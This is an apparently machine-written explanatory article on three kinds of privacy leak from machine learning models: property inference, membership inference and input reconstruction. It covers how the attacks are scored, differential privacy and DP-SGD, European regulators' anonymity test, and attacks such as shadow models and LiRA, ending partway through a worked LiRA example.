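# Property inference, membership inference and input reconstruction: three kinds of privacy leak in machine learning

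## Models, updates and how an attacker's success is measured

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through a collection of examples, such as medical records, photographs or private messages. Someone who queries the finished model, or sees what computers send each other while training it, may be able to learn a statistic about the whole collection (property inference), find out whether a given record was in it (membership inference) or recover a record's content (input reconstruction). Researchers study these leaks mostly by attacking models they have trained for the purpose, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they score the attacks.

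### How training leaves a trace of the data

The training set is a collection of examples, usually inputs $x$ paired with their correct answers $y$. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, describe it as a sample from an unknown true distribution. Developers want a model that does well on the whole distribution, but they can fit it only to the sample.

The loss is a number for how wrong the model is on one example. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step takes a small batch $B$ of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the weights $\theta$ a short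 way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

A model that predicts $wx$, with a single weight $w$, illustrates why the result depends on the data. The loss is the squared error, and $w$ starts at 1. The record $x = 2$, $y = 6$ has a loss of 16 and a gradient of $2x(wx - y) = -16$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss on that record falls to 5.76. If the record had been $x = 2$, $y = 2$, the gradient would have been zero and the weight would not have changed. The new weight and the gradient therefore both carry information about the record. Anyone who knows that $w$ was 1 and sees a gradient of $-16$ can rule out every record except those with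 $x(x-y) = -8$.

A real network retains some information about single records even after millions of such updates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that networks can fit training sets with purely random labels. Random labels follow no general pattern, so a model that fits them has to store something about the individual examples.

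### Federated learning and what the server sees

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of participants. Each participant computes an update on its own data and returns it, and the server combines the updates into new weights.

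In the simplest variant, the update is the participant's average gradient. The server weights each gradient by the number of records behind it and takes one step. In federated averaging, each participant takes many steps locally before reporting back. With 600 records, batches of 50 and five passes over the data, one update combines 60 steps. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a working system. In its pseudocode, the participant returns its number of records and the change in its weights multiplied by that number. A server that receives this message separately from the others can therefore divide by the number of records to recover the exact change in the weights. If the participant took only one ordinary gradient step, dividing that change by the learning rate and flipping the sign gives the gradient.

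McMahan and colleagues present this as a privacy gain, arguing that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it isn't very reassuring because it still allows an update to reveal everything. Their footnote describes a case close to this, in which the model's input is a list of which words a text contains and the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

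### What the attacker can see and do

Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs to the model and read the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. Some services return a probability for every label, and others return only the top label. White-box access means the attacker has the weights, as is normal when a model runs on customers' own devices. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the network's architecture or the public model its developers started from. Usage varies a little. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, while Rigaki and Garcia apply it to anyone with the weights or the training gradients.

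Seeing the updates differs from holding only the final weights because the updates record the whole course of training. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, compared the two on image classifiers, using an attacker who already knew every training record except the target (an informed adversary). When training added little protective noise, the attack that used all the gradients produced reconstructions orders of magnitude closer to the missing image than the attack on the final model did. Part of that gap may come from the particular attacks, since neither is known to be the best possible.

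Some attackers also interfere with training. They may add their own records to the training set, which is called poisoning, or send malicious updates as participants in federated learning. A dishonest server can send participants a model it has altered so that their updates reveal more about their data.

Most attackers need something to compare the model with. A low loss on a patient's record could mean that the record was in the training set, or only that it is typical and easy to predict. To tell these apart, the attacker can train reference models (also called shadow models) on similar data, some with the record and some without, and see which group the target model resembles. To infer a statistic such as the proportion of women in the training data, the attacker can train some models on data with 30% women and others on data with 50%, and look for a difference between the two groups.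 According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), one leading attack of this kind needs dozens of reference models to give reliable estimates, which is too many to be practical when the target model is large.

### The privacy game

To pin down what counts as success, researchers borrowed a device from cryptography. A privacy game is a random experiment between a challenger, who plays the part of the system's owner, and an attacker. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the variants and put them in a common form. For membership it runs like this:

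1. The challenger draws a training set from the distribution.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret. On heads the challenger picks a record from the training set, on tails a fresh one from the distribution.
3. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
4. The attacker receives the model and the record, knows the distribution and the training method, and guesses how the coin fell.

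Repeating the game many times gives the attacker's success rate. Measuring other leaks requires a different secret in step 2, such as which of two distributions the data came from or the content of a record.

Small changes to the rules of the game can greatly affect an attacker's measured success. In one variant, the challenger makes sure that the fresh record is not also in the training set. Suppose that one record makes up half of the distribution. It is then almost certain to be in any training set of decent size, so the challenger almost never offers it as a fresh record. An attacker who answers "member" whenever that record turns up, and "non-member" otherwise, is right about three times in four without looking at the model. Salem and colleagues use this case, which comes from earlier work, to show that an attacker can succeed in such a game even when the model leaks nothing.

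### Baseline and advantage

The same trap is more familiar from attributes that most people share. Say that 95% of the people in a data set have no criminal record. An attacker who names "no criminal record" for everyone scores 95%, and has learned nothing about anyone. The figure means something only next to a baseline, the success that the attacker would have had without the model or update. Advantage puts the two together:

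$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{success} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

An attacker who succeeds 96% of the time against the 95% baseline has an advantage of $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, a fifth of the way from the baseline to 100%. When the secret is a fair coin flip, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantage is twice the success rate, minus one.

Some authors also use "advantage" for the plain difference between success and baseline. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, prefer the ratio, because a rise from 0.75 to 0.95 seems much worse for privacy than one from 0.1 to 0.3. Both differences are 0.2, but the ratios are 0.8 and 0.22. The ratio is less reliable when the baseline is close to 1, however. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 gives a ratio of 0.9, though a gap that small could easily be measurement error.

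Choosing the baseline is harder than applying the formula. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested attacks that fill in an unknown field of a person's record. For race in US census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time. Two of the attacks were right 6% of the time. The best reached 83%, an advantage of 0.23 over the naive guess. But statistical prediction from the person's other fields, with no access to the attacked model, reached 82%, and against that baseline the advantage shrinks to about 0.06. Francis and Wagner report a similar drop for a well-known 2014 attack on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its improvement over the baseline falls from 22% to 3% if the baseline is the same attack run on people whose data were not used in training.

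Francis and Wagner's baseline is the strongest prediction that anyone could make about a person from everybody else's data. Measuring an attack against it isolates what the person lost by being included, but leaves out any general pattern that the attacker learned from the model. A real attacker may not have everybody else's data and may need the model to learn that pattern. Jayaraman and Evans measured this effect on Texas hospital records by counting how many of an attacker's 100 most confident guesses of Hispanic ethnicity were right. With 5,000 sample records to learn from, prediction without the model got 62% right and a white-box attack got 64%. With 50 sample records, the figures were 24% and 50%. An attacker can therefore have almost no advantage over one reasonable baseline and a large advantage over another, so a reported advantage is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

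### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

Attackers usually give each record a score, then label every record above some threshold as a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members they label as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members they label as members. For example, four members might have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four non-members might have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

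| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 75% |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Here the member scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a game with a fair coin, the advantage at any one threshold is TPR minus FPR.

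Carlini and colleagues argue that accuracy and AUC are the wrong summaries for privacy. They imagine an attacker who identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and tosses a coin for the rest, and another who is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, yet only the former can harm anyone. It happens with real attacks as well. On a classifier of small photographs, accusing the records with the lowest loss was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of records with the very lowest losses, where the attacker should have been surest, the accusation was right only 48% of the time. Their remedy is to report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. (This takes thousands of non-members to measure. With the four above, no rate between 0 and 25% exists.)

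Even an attack with a low FPR can be wrong in most of its accusations if members are rare among the candidates. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% is right in 99% of its accusations when half the candidates are members, but in only about 9% when one in a thousand is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the precision of a leading attack based on reference models fell from near-perfect to much lower, against models that generalise well, when the test assumed a realistic imbalance between members and non-members and set thresholds from the reference models.

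### Average, individual and worst case

In the privacy game, the way the target record is chosen determines whose risk the attacker's success rate measures. If the challenger draws the record at random, the success rate is an average over people. If the record is fixed beforehand, the success rate is the risk for that individual. If the attacker can choose an outlier that the model could only have predicted correctly by memorising it, the success rate approaches the worst-case risk.

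TPR at a low FPR can miss a leak that affects only one person, because researchers normally compute it over a whole population of records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes only whether a certain person's record was in the training set. That person has no privacy, yet over a data set of 50,000 records the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most one in 50,000. The defence therefore appears to protect privacy, and adding more people to the test makes it look even better. Detecting the leak requires training the model many times, sometimes with that record and sometimes without it, and counting how often the attack succeeds on that record.

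### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee of this sort. It applies to a randomised procedure $M$, for example a training algorithm with noise in it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the condition for any two data sets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results:

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

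In words, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$, which should be less than one divided by the number of records. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for every data set and every record, including outliers, whatever else the attacker knows.

DP-SGD, from the same paper, is the standard way to train a neural network under this condition. It changes the ordinary training step in two places. It clips the gradient $g_i$ of each record, which means shrinking it to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer and leaving it alone otherwise:

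$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)}$$

With $C = 4$, the gradient of $-16$ from the one-weight model becomes $-4$. The algorithm then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, before dividing by the group size $L$ and taking the step:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The last term is an independent Gaussian random number for each weight, with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so without clipping, a single unusual record could stand out from any fixed amount of noise. The noise also reduces the model's accuracy, because it obscures useful patterns as well as information the model should not learn.

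Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, and $\varepsilon$ for the whole run is calculated by adding up the effects of the steps. For one setting with 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained an $\varepsilon$ of 9.34 with the best earlier accounting method and 1.26 with their own, although the training and noise were identical. An $\varepsilon$ is therefore a proven upper bound on the leak, which may actually be much smaller.

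The guarantee covers the noisy gradients as well as the finished model, so it can also protect people whose updates are sent over a network. In federated learning, however, if the server adds the noise, the guarantee holds against those who see the model afterwards but not against the server, which has already received the exact updates.

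## How the three kinds of leak are told apart

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the scans and records of 10,000 patients. An outsider might try to learn what share of the patients are women (property inference), whether the hospital used the record of a particular patient, Ana (membership inference), or what Ana's scan looks like (input reconstruction). These examples are easy to tell apart, but many published attacks fall between the three kinds, and researchers have given the same attack several names.

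### What the attacker starts with and what comes out

In each case the attacker has the model, or the updates from training it. The rest differs:

| | What else the attacker starts with | What the attacker outputs | Whom the secret concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Rival guesses about the data, such as 30% or 50% women | The guess that fits better | The patients as a group |
| Membership inference | Ana's complete record | "Used" or "not used" | Ana, but only her presence |
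| Input reconstruction | Sometimes nothing, sometimes every other patient's record | A scan | Ana, and the content of her record |

In the privacy game that Salem and colleagues define for property inference, the attacker guesses which of two distributions the training data came from. Strictly speaking, the secret is therefore the make-up of the population that the hospital drew on, not of the 10,000 patients. With so many patients, the difference hardly matters. If half the population are women, the share among 10,000 random patients will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. With 50 patients, the range would be roughly 36% to 64%, so the patients' make-up could be quite different from the population's.

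An attacker who tests for membership already has Ana's scan, so the attack can't reveal what it looks like. Input reconstruction produces a much larger output, and its definition needs a threshold for how close a copy must be to count. Salem and colleagues use two numbers, a largest permitted error $\eta$ and a probability $\gamma$. Under their definition, training is robust if no attacker, even one who knows the other 9,999 records, can get within $\eta$ of the missing record with a probability above $\gamma$. In some attacks on language models, the attacker tries to obtain any training text at all, and the score depends on how much of the output was in the training set. Someone who attacked the hospital this way could end up with a patient's scan without knowing whose it was.

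### How the division arose

Research on property inference began with trade secrets. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, asked what a company gives away to competitors when it sells a trained classifier. They trained a further classifier to tell apart reference models whose data did or did not have some property. With a speech recogniser they could identify the accent of the people whose voices had trained it, and with a classifier of internet traffic they could tell whether a certain kind of traffic had been in the training data. They wrote that they were "not interested in privacy leaks", since recordings of common words are nobody's secret. Their demonstration was an easy one: they used strongly biased training sets, and acknowledged that the resulting classifiers would probably be too poor to sell. (Salem and colleagues credit the idea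 to a later paper, by Ganju and colleagues in 2018.)

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "model inversion" in a study of privacy. Its attack, which Francis and Wagner later re-examined, targets a model that predicts a patient's warfarin dose from age, height, weight, other background information and the variants of two genes. The attacker knows the patient's background and correct dose, and wants to learn a gene variant. The attack tries each possible variant in the model and favours those that are common and bring the predicted dose close to the correct one. At its best, it was only about five percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the original data specifically to predict the variant.

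In 2015 the same name came to cover a quite different kind of attack. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart guessed how people had answered sensitive survey questions, such as whether they had cheated on a partner, which resembles the warfarin attack. But they also attacked face recognition, starting with only a person's name. They searched for the image that the model matched to that name with the greatest confidence, and got a blurry but recognisable face. Online workers who saw it picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time for one of the three models tested, and less often for the other two.

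In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) doubted that everything a model reveals about a person is a breach of privacy. If a model uncovers a link between people's visible features and their genetic risk of a disease, anyone can use that link to learn something about a stranger's genes, even if the model's creator never had the stranger's data. No creator of a useful model can prevent this, because a model is useful only if its patterns hold beyond the training set. Shokri and colleagues therefore asked what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone else. The most basic such fact is that they were in the training set. Geneticists already knew another form of this problem, in which published statistics about a mixed pool of DNA are used to judge whether a particular person's DNA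 is in it.

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) divided leaks differently. They called the leaks that others had found in gradients "shallow". These included unordered lists of words, whether a given record was in a batch, whether a batch contained a record with some trait, and synthetic images that resembled the training images. They called their own attack "deep" because it recovered the records themselves, with images almost identical to the originals and sentences that contained only small mistakes.

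"Deep" here means both that the attack recovers more and that the attacker needs less help. Zhu and colleagues stress that they needed only the gradient and the shared network, with no labels or generative model. The two need not go together, since an informed adversary who recovers Ana's scan perfectly has had a great deal of help. The split also groups the share of women with Ana's presence, although only her presence is a fact about her.

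### One attack, several names

Surveys of the field mostly agree that property inference and membership inference are separate groups. Many add model extraction, which means copying the model itself and threatens its owner more than the people in the data. Attribute inference, filling in an unknown field of a person's record, has no settled place. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, and Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, put it in different groups, and so do the surveys of Salem and of Rigaki and their co-authors:

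| Survey | Main groups | Where attribute inference goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and Garcia | Membership inference, reconstruction, property inference, model extraction | Under reconstruction |
| Jegorova and colleagues | Membership inference, model extraction, property inference, reconstruction | Under membership inference |
| Salem and colleagues | Membership, attribute and property inference, reconstruction, and a game for differential privacy | In a group of its own |
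| Wu and colleagues | Membership inference, model extraction, model inversion, property inference | Under model inversion, next to reconstruction |

The term "attribute inference" has two meanings. In research on machine learning models, it means using a model to fill in a missing field in a person's record. Elsewhere in privacy research, as Rigaki and Garcia point out, it means inferring something sensitive about a person from public information, such as a social media profile. Rigaki and Garcia leave this second kind out of their survey because it doesn't involve attacking a model trained on the person's data, though it may be just as harmful.

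"Property inference" has also changed meaning. According to Wu and colleagues, it used to mean guessing an unknown fact about one member of a social network, and only later came to mean inferring a statistic of a whole training set. They list many other conflicting uses of terms. One paper treats membership inference as a special case of attribute inference, another treats both membership and property inference as kinds of model inversion, and a third uses "feature inference" for what others call model inversion. Their own survey, which aims to clarify the terminology, at one point uses its abbreviation for membership inference where it clearly means model inversion.

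"Model inversion" can refer to different attacks, so someone who reads that a defence stops it doesn't know whether the defence prevents an attacker from recovering a gene variant, a blurry image of a face or an exact scan.

### Cases on the border

The most useful rule is to classify an attack by whom the secret concerns and what it reveals about them, regardless of technique. This rule settles most of the difficult cases, though it sometimes classifies them differently from the surveys.

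Attribute inference is a partial form of input reconstruction, because the secret is part of one person's record. For example, an attacker might know Ana's age, weight and warfarin dose and want her gene variant. The attacker can complete her record with each possible variant and test which version was in the training set, so one could argue that attribute inference belongs under membership inference. But this is only one method, and the attacker still ends up with a gene variant.

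It is harder to tell whether the training data leaked at all. Salem and colleagues distinguish two games: attribute inference, where the target is someone in the training set, and what they call model inversion, following an earlier paper, where the target is anyone from the population. Success in model inversion may come entirely from general patterns, and they leave open whether it counts as a privacy risk. Fredrikson and co-authors' attack on warfarin did little better on patients in the training set than on others, so most of its success came from general patterns. On the survey data, their improved attack made no false accusations about people in the training set and was significantly less precise about everyone else, so the model clearly leaked information about the people who had answered the survey.

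The face attack is hard to classify because its output is not a training record. Shokri and colleagues argue that it yields an average of the features that characterise a class. In a face recogniser each class is one person, so the average is a picture of that person. They ran the same kind of attack on a classifier of small photographs with classes such as "cat" and "truck". The results were unrecognisable or, at best, as with the trucks, vaguely resembled an average of the whole class.

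How the attack is classified depends on the model's labels. If the hospital's model sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", the attack gives at most a typical tumour scan, which describes a group and is closer to property inference. If the model identifies patients by their scans, the attack gives an approximate picture of Ana's body. This leaks her data, even though the picture matches none of the scans the hospital used and might not be close enough to any of them to count as input reconstruction. Rigaki and Garcia keep both cases under reconstruction, but separate actual reconstructions of the data from "class representatives" and probable values.

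Batches raise a similar problem. An update in federated learning may come from a few dozen patients, and an attacker may want to know whether any of them has a pacemaker. Rigaki and Garcia call this property inference, which seems right for a few dozen patients. But the answer becomes more personal as the batch shrinks, and in a batch of one it is a fact about one patient. If the attacker also knows who sent the update, the attack is attribute inference.

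*A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes membership inference as property inference about a single sample. This is logically correct, since "contains Ana's record" is a property that a training set either has or lacks. Input reconstruction could even be described as a long series of property inferences. But a definition that broad would no longer distinguish leaking a hospital's statistics from leaking Ana's medical history. In the paper's experiments, an attacker learned much less about properties of the data when two organisations shared gradients averaged over a batch than when they shared the network's internal representation of each sample. This suggests that averaging over a batch makes a difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, since gradients and representations differ in other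 ways too.

An attacker may also try to learn whether a person took part without having any of the records that person contributed. For example, the attacker might know what Ana's scans generally look like but have none of the scans the hospital used. Salem and colleagues describe a game for this in which many people each contribute several records. In one version Ana is among them, and in the other a random person takes her place. The attacker knows only the distribution of Ana's data and must say which version happened. Formally this is property inference, because the attacker is choosing between two distributions. But the distributions differ only in whether Ana took part, so by the rule above it is membership inference. Salem and colleagues acknowledge both readings and put the game under distribution inference. They class a related game, in which the attacker has the person's actual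 records, as membership inference.

The last case is the unordered list of words that an attacker can read off some updates, as in the example from McMahan and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues call this leak shallow because it is hard to recover the sentence. Wu and colleagues describe the same leak in their section on membership inference. If the update comes from one message, though, the words are part of that message's content, and the leak is best called a partial reconstruction. If the update comes from hundreds of messages by many people, the list is closer to a property of the group.

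### Whether some kinds of leak are worse than others

The amount of information a leak reveals is a poor guide to the harm it does. Words like "shallow", "deep" and "tier" suggest a ranking with statistics at the bottom and complete records at the top, which is reasonable as a description of the amount of information. A yes or no about whether Ana is in the training data is at most one bit, while a small greyscale scan of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about half a million bits uncompressed.

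If the hospital is an HIV clinic and trains its model only on its own patients, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has HIV. Shokri and colleagues give a similar example, in which knowing that a patient's record was used to train a model for dosing a medicine reveals that the patient has the disease the medicine treats. The conclusion is less certain if the data set also includes healthy people for comparison. The attacker also learns little if the record they already hold mentions the disease.

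On a social network, membership can be less sensitive than the data itself. Anyone may be able to see that Ana has an account, so learning that it was in the training data might reveal nothing she wanted to hide, while exposing her private photographs could do her great harm. In the warfarin attack, too, membership would have revealed little, because the attacker already knew that the patient took the drug and at what dose. The attacker wanted to learn which genetic variant the patient had.

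A recovered record is not always dangerous either, because an attacker who obtains a scan without a name may be unable to connect it to anyone. Jegorova and colleagues note that the risk depends on factors such as the size of the data set and what other data are publicly available. They add that an X-ray could identify a patient through, for example, handwritten notes on the image or a recognisable implant. A face is easier to connect to a person, and Wu and colleagues warn that criminals could use reconstructed faces to get through security systems.

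Property inference can harm a company even if it harms no individual. The company in Ateniese and colleagues' example might have a better product than its rivals because of the mix of accents in its recordings. The makers of a malware detector might need to keep their test environment secret because attackers could use that information to avoid detection. Revealing a statistic can also harm a group. If a clinic's model revealed that an unusually large share of its patients from one neighbourhood had a stigmatised disease, people who lived there could suffer for it, including those who had never visited the clinic.

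Some of these attacks can help the people concerned. An auditor could use property inference to check whether a data set under-represents women, and a person could use membership inference to find out whether a company had trained on their data without permission. More generally, Salem and colleagues argue that the consequences of a successful attack depend mainly on the attacker's goal and the system's design, including how sensitive its training data are, and less on how much access the attacker had.

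### How European regulators use the categories

In Europe, these attacks have become part of a legal test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, so whether it covers a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. Jegorova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models did not fall under the GDPR, but noted an argument that membership inference might change this. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, and that the authorities should judge each claim of anonymity individually.

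A later presentation by the EDPB secretariat (2025) summarises the test. A model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could directly extract the personal data used to create it, or obtain such data by querying it. To assess a developer's claim of anonymity, authorities can look at how the developer chose and prepared the data, trained the model and limited its outputs, and at audits and documentation. They can also look at how well the model resists attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction attacks.

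The EDPB's list would be untidy as a taxonomy. Regurgitation, where a model repeats its training data, overlaps with reconstruction, and model inversion could mean several of the other items. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, because missing an attack is worse than testing for it twice. The list leaves out property inference. This omission fits the purpose of the law, since the share of women among 10,000 patients is not personal data. The EDPB thus groups membership inference with reconstruction, because it asks whether a leak reveals something about an identifiable person. Zhu and colleagues had grouped membership inference with property inference, because they asked how much of the record a leak reveals.

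The EDPB has since drafted broader guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou (2026) explains in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Her example is genetic data, where information about a person's relatives can help to identify that person. If authorities applied the same approach to models, the hospital's model might be anonymous for a customer who could only query it, but personal data for a company that had the weights and a large collection of similar scans.

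## Membership inference: was this record used in training?

According to Carlini and colleagues, membership inference is the simplest and most widely used attack for checking how well a model protects its training data. Its output is a yes or no that anyone who knows the training set can check. Early attacks applied the same standard to every record. Later attacks compare how models behave on a particular record when trained with and without it, and they identify far more members with confidence. Their success still depends heavily on how the developers trained the model and on how rare members are among the candidate records.

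### Where the non-members come from

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) defined the membership game described earlier, and most later versions start from it. The challenger trains a model on a set $S$ of records from a distribution $\mathcal D$ and flips a fair coin to choose whether to give the attacker a record from $S$ or a fresh one from $\mathcal D$. The attacker must guess which it was given.

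Under this rule, a fresh record is drawn from the whole distribution, so it may also be in $S$, and an attacker who correctly recognises it as a member loses. The highest possible advantage is therefore below 1 by the probability that a fresh record is already in the training set, which is tiny in most real data. The rule also ensures that the record alone doesn't help the attacker guess the coin flip. A random member of a random sample is itself a random draw from $\mathcal D$, so the record has the same distribution whichever way the coin fell, and any advantage has to come from the model.

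Carlini and colleagues, among others, draw non-members only from outside $S$. This rule let the attacker in Salem and colleagues' earlier example succeed without using the model, by guessing that a very common record was a member. The strategy works only if some records are more common than others, so it hardly matters in tests on photographs that are all different, but it could matter for short questionnaires that many people fill in identically.

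Salem and colleagues also examine a version of membership inference in which the training data and the candidate records come from different distributions. They prove that this version mixes membership inference with property inference. An attacker can do well by working out which population the training data came from, without detecting whether any particular record was used.

### A single threshold on the loss

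Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. The simplest attack in Yeom and colleagues' paper assumes that the loss can't exceed some maximum $B$. The attacker queries the model once and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the record. The advantage is then exactly

$$\frac{\text{average loss on fresh records} - \text{average loss on training records}}{B}$$

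The numerator is a standard measure of overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training data than on new data. For a classifier, the loss can be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The attacker then answers "member" whenever the model gets the label right. If the model labels every training record correctly but only 80% of new ones, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 80%. The advantage is therefore 0.2, and the attacker wins 60% of the time.

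A more refined version of the attack compares a record's loss with the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Yeom and colleagues tested it on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). It identified over 99% of the members in each. With random guessing, 50% of the records labelled as members would have been members. With the attack, the figure was 50.5% for MNIST, where the networks barely overfitted, 69.4% for CIFAR-10 and 87.4% for CIFAR-100.

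Overfitting is enough to make this attack work, but a model can leak membership without it. To prove this, Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training program. For each record, it uses a secret key to generate a meaningless extra input with an arbitrary label, and trains on that too. An accomplice who has the key and Ana's record can generate the same input and check whether the model returns the expected label. This worked on image networks however well they generalised, and the networks lost very little accuracy. Ordinary training can also leak more than the amount of overfitting suggests. Carlini and colleagues found that some models were 100 times more vulnerable than others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

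A single threshold works less well because records differ in difficulty. A high loss is good evidence that the model never trained on a record. Carlini and colleagues found that "non-member" was always right for the 1% of photographs with the highest loss. A low loss is much weaker evidence, because easy records have a low loss even when the model never trained on them. In their test, the loss threshold identified members no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

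### Learning from shadow models

Shokri and colleagues use a second model to detect membership. The attacker trains several shadow models on data like the target's, using the same method or the same cloud service, and then queries each one with records it was trained on and records it wasn't. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per class, which the attacker labels "in" or "out". The attacker uses these labeled outputs to train a separate attack classifier for each class, because a model's typical outputs differ between classes. Finally, the attacker takes the target model's output on Ana's record and gives it to the classifier for that record's class.

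The attacker may not need real data for the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues generated records by querying the target model. They started from a random record, altered it repeatedly and kept the alterations that made the model more confident of a chosen class. They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, while guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy against Google's models was 90% when the shadow models used only generated data. On Texas hospital records, the attack's accuracy was over 70%.

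Even at these accuracies, an attack can wrongly label many non-members as members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports that the same attack, on another set of shopping records, had an advantage of almost 0.5, but only about 67% of the records it labelled as members were members. If half the candidates are members, those figures imply that it labelled nearly all the members and about half of the non-members as members. Choosing the threshold to make these labels more reliable raised the 67% to just over 73%.

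### LiRA: comparing a record with itself

The attack classifier still judges Ana's record by what is typical of its class. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues' paper, judges it by how models treat that very record:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with Ana's record and half without.
2. Get the probability $p$ that each model assigns to the record's correct label, and convert it into a score $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
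3. Calculate the mean and variance of the scores from the models with the record ($\mu_{\text{in}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$) and from those without it ($\mu_{\text{out}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$).
4. Get the target model's score $s$ on the record and compute

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

5. Accuse the record if $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold.

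$\mathcal N$ is the height of the normal (bell) curve at $s$. Step 2 converts the probabilities because raw probabilities bunch up near 1. The conversion spreads them out, so 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9, and the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.

Suppose that the scores average 4 with Ana's record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the hospital's model scores 4.2. Then

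$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(4.2-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(4.2-2)^2/2}} = \frac{e^{-0.02}}{e^{-2.42}} = e^{2.4} \approx 11$$

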